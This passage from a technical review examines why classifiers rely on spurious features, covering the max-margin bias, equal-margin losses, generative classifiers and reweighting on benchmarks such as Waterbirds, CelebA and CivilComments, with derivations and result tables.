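| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 100% / 0% |

Below about 256 noise dimensions, the noise and the spurious feature cannot separate the training data, and the max-margin classifier ignores both. This threshold would be 500 if the two groups were equal in size, but it is lower here because a small minority is easier to memorise. The spurious feature overtakes the core feature at about 750 dimensions. So the main claim of Puli and colleagues holds well outside the range of their theorem. With a minority of 10% and fewer dimensions than examples, the max-margin classifier can do worse than chance on the minority.

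Their comments on balancing the groups are consistent with the same calculation. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Discarding majority examples does, but training on less data increases overfitting. With d = 1,000, keeping 100 examples from each group would raise minority accuracy from 33% to about 69% and lower majority accuracy from 99% to about 69%.

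### Was the trained model a max-margin classifier?

According to the table, the max-margin classifier for the reported run makes almost no errors on the test set, while the trained model misclassified most of it. The reported accuracies confirm that the trained model was far from the max-margin classifier, without relying on the approximation.

On a new majority example, the margin is normally distributed with mean w_y + B w_z and standard deviation r, the length of the noise weight vector. The majority accuracy of 90% implies that this mean is 1.28r. The minority accuracy of 30% implies that the minority mean, w_y − B w_z, is −0.52r. Solving the two equations gives w_y = 0.38r and B w_z = 0.90r, so the core weight accounts for about 12% of the squared norm.

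In the max-margin classifier, it must account for more than half. The classifier's squared norm equals the sum of its coefficients on the training examples, as in the derivation of the leave-one-out bound. Every example's core feature is exactly 1 after multiplication by the label, so the core weight equals the same sum, ‖w‖². The core weight's share of the squared norm is therefore also ‖w‖², or 1/γ², where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

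We can bound γ from above by multiplying each example by its label, averaging the minority and the majority separately, and taking the midpoint of the two averages. At this midpoint, the spurious features cancel, the core feature is 1, and the noise has a squared length of about 0.83, so the total squared length is about 1.83. The nearest example's distance from the boundary, γ, cannot exceed the midpoint's length. So γ² is at most about 1.83, and the core weight's share is at least about 55%.

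Unfinished convergence may explain the gap. The main text describes the model after 50,000 epochs and the appendix mentions 100,000, but the direction of the weights converges only logarithmically, so it may not have settled even at a training loss of 10⁻⁹. The choice of optimiser may also explain the gap. Puli and colleagues do not name the one they used for this run, but in a related experiment they used AdamW, which scales each weight's updates separately and may therefore converge to a different solution. Either way, the run shows that training can fail badly on an easy task, but it is not evidence that the max-margin classifier fails there.

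The related experiment is closer to the theory. It used 800 dimensions, 1,000 examples and a small penalty on the weights (a coefficient of 10⁻⁸). Test accuracy was about 50%, which was higher than without the penalty. The table implies 51% for the max-margin classifier on the same test distribution, although a single match could be a coincidence. Larger penalties lowered accuracy below its no-penalty level. Puli and colleagues suggest that when the weights have to stay small, the large spurious feature can reduce the loss with less weight than the core feature needs.

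They also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples with d = 100 and B = 10. After 40,000 epochs, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰ but its test accuracy was still below 40%. A linear model could not have memorised the exceptions with so few noise dimensions. The network has other ways to memorise them because it has about 20,000 weights, but neither the theorem nor the calculation above applies to it.

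### The disagreement with earlier work

Puli and colleagues make two objections to the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues. One is that a positive spurious weight need not cause errors, because errors depend on whether the spurious contribution exceeds the core one. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 200, and it had 100% test accuracy despite a positive spurious weight.

The objection is correct, and the calculations for digits and backgrounds in the previous section led to the same conclusion. But with 200 dimensions, the max-margin classifier in this example almost certainly puts no weight on the spurious feature, so the trained model's weight on it would have to come from how the model was trained. In Nagarajan and colleagues' terms, that would be closer to a statistical skew than to a geometric one.

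The other objection, that Nagarajan and colleagues studied overparameterised models, applies to their random-feature experiments but not to their obesity data, which had far more people than features. In that data, accuracy on the minority was poor but not below chance. Theorem 1 does guarantee worse-than-chance accuracy, whereas the bounds of Nagarajan and colleagues do not.

The two accounts are otherwise compatible. If the noise counts as part of the core features, the task of Puli and colleagues meets all five constraints of an easy task, and it gives a reason for the geometric skew. The norm grows with the sample because the noise becomes less useful for memorising examples. With d = 300, fitting the 100 minority examples alone takes a norm of about 0.58, because the noise can supply much of the margin. Fitting all 1,000 without the spurious feature takes a norm of 1, because there are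 too many examples for the noise to help.

According to Puli and colleagues, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) also considers linear classification with a perfect core feature, but concludes that ERM learns only that feature. Puli and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the noise dimensions, which Ahuja and colleagues leave out.

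Without noise, the task of Puli and colleagues reduces to the four-point dataset, where a single minority example is enough to rule out any weight on the spurious feature. Adding enough noise lets the classifier satisfy that example's constraint by memorising it, so the example no longer rules out weight on the spurious feature.

Noise alone does not make the max-margin classifier favour the spurious feature, however. In the table's setting, the classifier behaves as in the noiseless case until there are about 256 noise dimensions, and it favours the core feature until there are about 750. The theorem is therefore only limited evidence against the max-margin bias in general. In their paper, Puli and colleagues call the bias unsuitable for tasks with a perfect core feature, but in the conference proceedings abstract they write that it "may be unsuitable". The weaker wording fits the linear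 task better, because whether the bias does harm there depends on the number of noise dimensions per example, the size of the minority and the scale of the spurious feature.

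## Training for equal margins instead of the largest margin

If the max-margin bias makes classifiers rely on spurious features, a training loss with a different bias should reduce that reliance. Puli and colleagues tested this with losses that favour uniform margins (the same margin on every training example). A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can have uniform margins, because the feature determines the label equally well everywhere. Also using a spurious feature tends to make the margins larger on the majority, where that feature helps, than on the minority, where it hurts.

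### Why equal margins single out the core feature

In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, each input has a perfect core feature, a larger spurious feature and d − 2 dimensions of Gaussian noise. They prove in Theorem 2 that if there are fewer dimensions than training examples, and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 its core weight is b and all its other weights are zero.

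The proof takes a few lines. Multiply each example by its label, and let sᵢ be +1 for a majority example and −1 for a minority one. Equal margins mean that, for every i,

B w_z sᵢ + w_y + w_e·εᵢ = b,

where w_z, w_y and w_e are the spurious, core and noise weights and εᵢ is the noise multiplied by the label. These are n linear equations in d unknowns, and the core-only classifier solves them. A second solution can exist only if the columns of coefficients are linearly dependent. The column of sᵢ and the column of ones are independent as long as the training set contains at least one example from each group. Each remaining column is a random Gaussian vector in n dimensions. It lies in the span of the columns before it with probability zero, because there are fewer than n of them. So there is no second solution.

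The theorem holds as long as there is at least one minority example. With 1,000 examples and a 90% correlation, the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

The max-margin classifier doesn't have to give every example the same margin. In the previous section's calculation, with 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, its accuracy on the minority was 33%. A classifier with equal margins would get every example right.

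### Four losses

Let ℓ(m) be the logistic loss, which always falls as the margin m grows. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that fall up to some margin and rise beyond it, so that training pulls every example towards the same margin. They call this approach margin control and tested four versions. In the table, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and T, u and λ are positive constants chosen in advance.

| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss |
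|---|---|---|
| Damped | ℓ(m(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.278T |
| Stitched | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, ℓ(2u − m) if m > u | u |
| Log penalty | ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + m²) | about 2.65 for λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λm² | about 1.18 for λ = 0.1 |

The main text of the paper mistakenly gives the best margin for the damped loss as 0.278T, when it should be 1.278T. With a = m/T, the damped input to the logistic loss is T·a/(1 + e^a). Its derivative is zero when e^(−a) = a − 1, so a = 1.278. The damped input there is T(a − 1) = 0.278T, which is its largest value. The appendix is consistent with the corrected margin, since it multiplies the model's output by 1.278 to put the best margin at 1.

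The losses differ in how strongly they correct margins that are too large. The stitched loss is symmetric about u, so with u = 1 it penalises a margin of 3 as much as a margin of −1. The damped loss levels off at log 2 for very large margins, so it barely corrects them. Spectral decoupling corrects a margin more strongly the further it overshoots.

On the linear task with 1,000 examples and 300 dimensions, models trained with each of the four new losses reached perfect or near-perfect test accuracy. Puli and colleagues report that this took 5,000 epochs, whereas a model trained with the logistic loss was still below 50% after 100,000. This is weaker support for their diagnosis than it seems, because by the earlier calculation the max-margin classifier for this dataset also makes almost no errors. The new losses have their minimum at finite weights, so gradient descent can reach it much sooner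 than it reaches the max-margin direction. The improvement may therefore come more from having an optimum that training can reach than from that optimum being a different classifier.

Margin control also raised the test accuracy of their two-layer network from below 40% to 100%, although Theorem 2 covers only linear classifiers.

### Results on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on three of the standard benchmarks, using a ResNet-50 for the images and the language model BERT for the comments. They compared margin control with ERM and two methods that train in two stages. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second one to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups.

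In one set of comparisons, they used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. In the other, they had no group labels at all and made these choices by accuracy averaged over the classes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the result using group labels before the slash and the result without them after it.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
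|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

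With group labels for validation, the best margin-control loss raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 82.8% on CelebA. Without any group labels, the gain on CelebA was larger, from 57.5% to 76.7%. Margin control took no longer per epoch than ERM, about 20 minutes on CelebA, compared with 80 for JTT and 180 for CNC.

These results date from 2023, and each is a mean over only two random seeds. With group labels, the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 points, almost as large as the gain. The best loss also varies by dataset, and choosing it by its test results slightly overstates the method's benefit. But all four losses beat ERM in all six comparisons, which chance or selection can't easily explain.

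A bigger doubt is that the losses had settings tuned for each class, while ERM had none. Puli and colleagues gave each class its own temperature or target output because one class makes up more than three quarters of the examples in each dataset. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found that balancing the classes alone raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 68.9%, with no group labels and no change of loss, but made no difference on Waterbirds. The class settings may therefore explain some of the gain on CelebA, but that explanation looks less likely for Waterbirds.

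CelebA doesn't quite fit the theory either, because its hair-colour labels contain errors. Puli and colleagues trained a model with the damped loss on a version of CelebA with equal group sizes, and the model reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%. They found many photographs of blond people labelled as not blond among its mistakes. The damped loss still has to fit such labels, because it pushes every example towards the same margin, but it improved on ERM.

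### Gradient starvation

One of the four losses, spectral decoupling, came from a different theory. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* (2021) to stop one feature from crowding out others during training. With the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0. If the model has learnt the background of an animal photograph well enough to give it a margin of 5, the factor drops to 0.007. Gradient starvation is the result: the photograph now provides almost no gradient for learning the animal's shape.

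The theory, as Puli and colleagues describe it, approximates the network by a function that is linear in its weights. A singular value decomposition then splits the training data into features, each with a strength and a share in every example. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed a special case in which the examples are nearly orthogonal, and showed that the model can depend more on an imperfect feature than on a perfect one. Their remedy penalises the squared output instead of the squared weights. This can help because, under a purely quadratic loss, progress along one singular direction doesn't change the gradient along the others, and adding the penalty λm² makes the logistic loss closer to quadratic.

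Puli and colleagues object that the theory assumes orthogonal examples and so cannot explain why spectral decoupling works on their linear task. When B = 10, two examples with the same label and the same spurious feature have an inner product of about 101, with 100 from the spurious feature and 1 from the core feature. With 300 dimensions, each example has a squared length of about 400, so the two are far from orthogonal. Equal margins explain the method's success without assuming orthogonality.

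The objection shows that the published analysis doesn't apply, but the fading gradient could still contribute. Starvation concerns the path of training, while Theorem 2 concerns where training ends. The path may well matter more on the linear task, because training with the logistic loss stopped far from its limit there.

### More dimensions than examples

Theorem 2 fails when there are more dimensions than examples, because many classifiers then give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing among them with a penalty on the weights. All the networks in their benchmark experiments were overparameterised and trained with such a penalty, and margin control still beat ERM.

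In a linear model, minimum-norm interpolation gives the smallest weights with equal margins. In the linear task, if the core and spurious features leave example i short of its target by rᵢ, the noise weights that make up the shortfalls have a squared norm of about Σ rᵢ²/(d − n). Minimising the total norm gives the values below for 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, and B = 10. The max-margin values come from the same approximation as in the previous section, and none of the figures come from the paper.

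| Dimensions | Max-margin: core / spurious contribution | Minority accuracy | Equal margins: core / spurious contribution | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 29% | 0.79 / 0.17 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 0.22 / 0.75 | 10% | 0.27 / 0.58 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 / 0.71 | 0% | 0.04 / 0.70 | 0% |

Just above 1,000 dimensions, equal margins still help a great deal. With them, the spurious feature overtakes the core feature at about 1,460 dimensions, compared with about 750 for the max-margin classifier. At 10,000 dimensions the two classifiers are practically the same, because almost every example is a support vector. In this task, equal margins raise the number of dimensions at which the classifier fails but don't prevent the failure. Pretrained networks may represent photographs with far fewer effective noise dimensions than they have weights, which could be why margin control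 helps with photographs.

### The same reliance under squared loss

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin bias is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features, because this reliance also appears under squared loss. For a label of ±1, the squared error equals (1 − m)², where m is the margin, so squared loss itself favours equal margins rather than large ones.

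They model the data as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, some much larger than others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) in their title describes how a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output. Under squared loss, the network learns these patterns independently, and it learns those with the largest eigenvalues fastest. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that the directions of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the cluster means have similar lengths.

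The larger clusters can keep their advantage after training has converged. If the cluster means are orthogonal, the weight in the direction of cluster k has size

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ its mean and v the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters of opposite labels with means of length 1 and shares of 90% and 10%. If v is zero, both weights are 1, whatever the shares. At v = 0.1 they are 0.9 and 0.5, and the classifier gets about 6% of the small cluster wrong but only 0.3% of the large one.

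So the effect depends on the variance within clusters, as Lim and colleagues stress. With that variance, no linear classifier can give every example the same margin, so minimising squared loss gives a compromise in which larger clusters count for more. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes a core feature that makes equal margins possible. On the linear task of Puli and colleagues with fewer dimensions than examples, training with squared loss would also end at the core-only classifier.

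Any method that optimised accuracy on the training distribution would still produce part of the tilt. The clusters overlap slightly, and the most accurate classifier through the origin has a ratio of about 0.69 between the two weights, compared with 0.56 for squared loss. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from an imperfect core feature, as it did in the blurred photographs of cows and camels.

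The result also applies to spectral decoupling when the penalty is strong. A large λ keeps the outputs near zero, where the logistic loss is close to a constant minus m/2. Adding the penalty gives −m/2 + λm², a squared error with a target of 1/(4λ) instead of 1, so the weights point in the same direction as under ordinary squared loss. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in the plane. Adding the penalty to squared loss did not move the boundary, and adding a strong penalty to the logistic loss moved the boundary to the same place.

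Lim and colleagues' evidence from photographs is less direct. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by hand to match what the network predicted on the test set. The comparison shows that the network's predictions follow directions it learns easily, but not why those directions are spurious.

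### Two readings of large learning rates

Changing the loss may not be the only way to even out the margins. In the CelebA experiments of Puli and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of ERM varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the weight decay. Only two of eight combinations took it above 60%, whereas every margin-control loss stayed above 70% with all eight. (They retuned the other settings of these losses for each combination, using group labels, so the comparison favours margin control.)

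They explain the good ERM runs as accidental margin control, in which large steps and strong weight decay make training unstable and so keep the margins from growing. The best model came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 0.7. In a run with smaller values of both settings, the minority had a clearly higher loss. Because the two runs differ in both settings, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of weight decay.

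Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, argue almost the opposite, that large learning rates help because the outputs grow quickly. Networks tend to learn the spurious feature first, so early in training they get the majority right and the minority wrong. As the outputs grow, the errors on the minority become confident, and the logistic loss penalises them heavily.

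Suppose the minority is 2.5% of the data and the network follows the spurious feature. If its outputs are ±1, minority examples account for about 10% of the loss and 7% of the total size of the gradients with respect to the outputs. If its outputs are ±5, these shares rise to 95% and 79%. The network then trains as if the minority had been heavily oversampled, until it stops relying on the spurious feature. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a small learning rate puts less pressure on the network to drop that feature, and the network can keep using it while memorising the minority examples.

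Their experiments are broader than those of Puli and colleagues. Most of the networks were trained at a constant learning rate, without explicit weight penalties, until they fitted all the training data. Most results are averages over at least three seeds. Raising the learning rate improved accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training broke down. This held for coloured digits, digits paired with objects and several architectures. A transformer trained on CelebA showed the same pattern in worst-group accuracy.

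In support of their mechanism, they found that this accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. The correlation doesn't establish causation, because the learning rate also affects many other things.

Weight decay's limit on margins cannot explain gains in networks trained without weight decay. Confident errors explain those gains better, but they may not explain the CelebA run that Puli and colleagues selected, which used strong weight decay and stopped early. Both effects could also occur in a single run, with the minority dominating the gradient first and the margins evening out later.

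Neither interpretation reveals much about the max-margin limit itself. In the linear theory of Soudry and colleagues, the limit is the same for every sufficiently small learning rate, so the learning rate changes only the path to it. Barsbey and colleagues stopped training most of their networks at perfect training accuracy, and such networks are probably still far from any limit.

### Generative classifiers

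A more drastic change is to use a generative classifier, which models the inputs instead of predicting labels directly from them. It learns what the inputs of each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to find the class under which a new input is most probable. Li and colleagues reasoned that such a model cannot stop learning once the background is enough to predict the label, because it has to model the whole image.

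For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture given its class. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, used the model to remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments with a class marker at the start of each, and chose the marker that made the comment most probable.

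They trained every model from scratch and used no group labels to choose settings. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on data like the training data and then under the shift. Besides the familiar benchmarks, it includes Camelyon and FMoW. Camelyon contains tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital absent from training. FMoW contains satellite images, and the test images come from a later period than the training images. Its score under the shift is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

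| Benchmark | ERM: same distribution / shift | Generative: same distribution / shift |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW, worst region | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large, but the baseline is low because the networks had no pretraining. Puli and colleagues' pretrained ERM model scored 70.8% on the same dataset. On CelebA the generative classifier was only half a point better than ERM with balanced classes, and on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

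Li and colleagues tested several explanations on CivilComments. For a standard classifier, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, as the starvation account predicts. For the generative classifier, the gradient stayed about equal in the two groups and rose slightly. A language model of the same size and architecture as the generative classifier, trained to predict the label after reading the comment, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the words of the comment as well barely changed this (35.4%), so modelling the text is not enough unless the model does so separately for each class. The image experiments have no matched control. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet 26 million, though larger ResNets did no better.

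They also compared two linear methods on a version of the linear task in which the core feature varies around the label with standard deviation σ. Logistic regression, which tends to the max-margin classifier on separable data, put substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative method, put almost none on it with as few as 16. When they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA became worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training data and under the shift.

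LDA fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and its weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to whitening the features within each class, so the scale of the spurious feature no longer matters. With unlimited data and a 90% correlation, the core feature contributes to the output in proportion to 1/σ², and the spurious feature in proportion to 0.8/0.36, or 2.2. At σ = 0.15 the core contribution is 44, twenty times the spurious one. At σ = 0.6 it is only 2.8, and LDA misclassifies more than a third of the minority.

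Lim and colleagues found the same limitation for squared loss. For linear models with more examples than dimensions, LDA's weights point in the same direction as those of a least-squares fit to the labels with an intercept. Both methods rely mainly on the core feature when it is nearly constant within each class, and shift towards the spurious feature as the core feature varies more.

With 32 examples and about 1,000 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that logistic regression did better on both kinds of data when the noise in the other dimensions was weak, and LDA did better when it was strong. For deep models, compute is also a concern, because a diffusion classifier has to run its network many times for every possible class to make a prediction. They describe the compute required as impractically high at present.

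## Waterbirds and CelebA: larger models and rare groups

If the training data has group labels, giving rare groups more weight in the loss takes less work than training a generative classifier. The usual scheme divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so every group counts equally. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this reweighting helps small models but stops helping once a model can fit every training example.

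### Model size and the worst group

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and fed the output into a layer of random ReLU units. They trained only a logistic regression on these units and varied the number of units from 1 to 10,000. The table gives the error on the worst test group, which is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy.

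| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, large models | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| ERM, any size | over 50% | about 44% |

The best small models were the CelebA network of width 1 and the Waterbirds model with 90 random units. They misclassify 12.4% and 17.7% of their worst training group, respectively, so neither fully fits its training data. The large models make no training errors and have a lower average test error, but they fail on the smallest groups, which are blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. With ERM, the lowest average errors were 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, both from large models.

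The Waterbirds results fit the theory well. The model is unregularised logistic regression, for which the max-margin limit has been proved, and reweighting leaves a large model with almost the same worst-group error as ERM. The CelebA networks had nonlinear layers and a small weight penalty, so the theory applies to them only loosely. On both datasets, a much stronger penalty kept even large models from fitting all the training data. This lowered the worst-group error of the reweighted models but raised their average error, and it did not help ERM.

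### A spurious feature that carries information

To find what drives the effect, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example has 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to a spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1. The attribute agrees with the label in 90% of examples. Averaging each set of features divides its noise variance by 100, so the core average is the label plus noise of variance 1, while the spurious average almost equals the attribute.

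The best predictor for the training distribution uses both averages. A core average of x contributes 2x to the log-odds, and the attribute contributes ln 9, or about 2.2. The predictor therefore follows the attribute unless the core average exceeds 1.1 in the opposite direction. The errors below were calculated for this dataset and do not come from the paper.

| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
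|---|---|---|---|
| Core average alone | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Attribute alone | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Best for the training distribution | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| Max-margin, unlimited noise dimensions | 1% | 58% | 7% |

In the experiments, the worst-group error of large reweighted models levelled off at around 55%, while the best small model reached 28.5%. The large models did about as badly on the minority as the ideal predictor for the unweighted data. The max-margin bias does harm by cancelling the reweighting, which would otherwise make the core average the only useful evidence. As with the blurred photographs of cows and camels, the bias does not create the reliance on the spurious feature.

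*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss on data like the training data. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, and that a precise but complex core feature might lead to the same failure for other reasons.

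They also varied the two properties of the data that matter in this calculation, the relative sizes of the groups and the precision of the spurious features compared with the core ones. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. With a 90% majority, small models did better only if the spurious features were at least as precise as the core ones. When they replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error.

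### Memorising as few points as possible

Sagawa and colleagues explain the behaviour of large models by a bias towards memorising fewer examples. A classifier that follows the attribute must memorise the minority examples, while one that follows the core features must memorise every example, from either group, on which those features are too noisy. If the minority is small enough, following the attribute requires memorising fewer examples.

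They made this precise with a linear model that has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ², however large N is. When N is large, using an example's noise vector to raise its margin by r adds r²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights.

With the variances from the synthetic dataset and n examples, a classifier without the core feature needs noise weights with a squared norm of about 0.36n/σ², nine tenths of it to fit the minority. A classifier without the spurious feature needs about 0.46n/σ². Using only the spurious feature therefore requires a smaller norm than using only the core feature whenever the minority makes up less than about 13% of the data. The max-margin classifier uses both features, and minimising the norm over the weights on both features gives the last row of the table above.

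Their Theorem 1 proves that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds once N is large enough. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and a minority share of at most 1 in 2,001, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. It also requires a core noise variance of at least 1, a spurious noise variance below about 0.004, and an upper limit on σ². Without noise features and with unlimited data, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter.

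These conditions are far more extreme than those of the experiments. They also make the spurious feature so informative that, with a core variance of 1 and a minority share of 1 in 2,001, the best predictor for the training distribution misclassifies more than 99% of the minority. The theorem therefore shows that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, but not that the max-margin classifier is worse than an ideal predictor trained without reweighting.

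### Reweighting examples or dropping them

Three examples are enough to show why weights do not affect the max-margin limit. Multiply each example by its label and write it as a core value followed by a spurious value. A blurred bird on its usual background is (0, 1), a clear bird on its usual background is (1, 1), and a clear bird on the wrong background is (1, −1). With core weight u and spurious weight v, the constraints are

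v ≥ 1, u + v ≥ 1 and u − v ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy the constraints are u = 2 and v = 1. With these weights, the classifier misclassifies a bird on the wrong background whenever the bird's core value is below 0.5.

Multiplying the third example's loss by 100 doesn't change the constraints, so it doesn't change the limit. Its only lasting effect is to increase that example's margin by ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to the blurred bird's. Both margins grow like log t during training, so a fixed advantage of 4.6 eventually makes no difference to the direction of the weights.

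Dropping the blurred bird removes the constraint v ≥ 1, and the solution becomes u = 1 and v = 0. Dropping the clear bird on its usual background would not change the solution, because that example is not a support vector. Discarding majority examples therefore helps only if it removes the hard ones. Keeping only a small random sample of the majority removes most of them.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, which kept 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On the subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted small model, with almost the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%). A large model trained by ERM on all the data had less than half their average error, so subsampling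 gives up average accuracy to reduce error on the rare groups.

### How quickly the weights lose their effect

The argument about limits doesn't establish whether weights still matter when training normally stops. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect on that number.

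The networks also came to agree on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the models trained with different weights gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine random starts, which removes some random variation. They still suggest that a large change in the weights had little effect by the end of training.

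Byrd and Lipton found the same fading when they flipped 5% of the training labels and when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. With BERT, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Reweighting can therefore work in practice because training stops long before the limit.

A penalty on the squared weights preserved some of the effect, because it stops the norm from growing until the support vectors dominate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't restrict the norm and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They object that, in practice, the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, which are chosen for other purposes.

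In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that gradient descent on a weighted logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction for linearly separable data, regardless of the weights. They extended the result to nonlinear networks under further separability assumptions.

### Losses that change the limit

Weights fade because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced it with a loss that falls like 1/m^α for large margins m. For linear models on separable data, they proved that gradient descent then converges to the direction of unit length that separates the data and minimises

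Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ its margin. Multiplying all the margins by a constant multiplies every term by the same factor, so the relative influence of the weights never fades.

Another remedy is to require a larger margin on rare classes or groups. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this by subtracting a constant from the output for the correct class before computing the loss. According to *LMFLOSS* (2022), the constant is proportional to 1/n^(1/4) for a class with n examples. A class with a tenth as many examples as another therefore gets a constant about 1.8 times as large.

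On separable data, subtracting a constant Δ of this kind from the margin m has the same weakness as a loss weight. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and e^(−(m − Δ)) = e^Δ · e^(−m), so subtracting Δ is the same as multiplying the loss by e^Δ. Wang and colleagues conclude that additive corrections are ineffective without regularisation or early stopping. The correction can last with a hinge loss that is zero once the margin reaches Δ, because the smallest model weights with zero loss must then give each class its own minimum margin.

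Multiplying the outputs by a constant for each class or group also changes the limit. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) proved that for linear models, these adjustments lead to a support vector machine that requires larger margins for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues proposed this kind of adjustment for the geometric skew. In the example with three birds, requiring a margin of k on the bird with the wrong background gives u = 1 + k and v = 1.

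The table gives the limiting ratio v/u for the three birds. In the first two rows, the factor is the weight on the bird with the wrong background; in the last row, it is the margin required for that bird.

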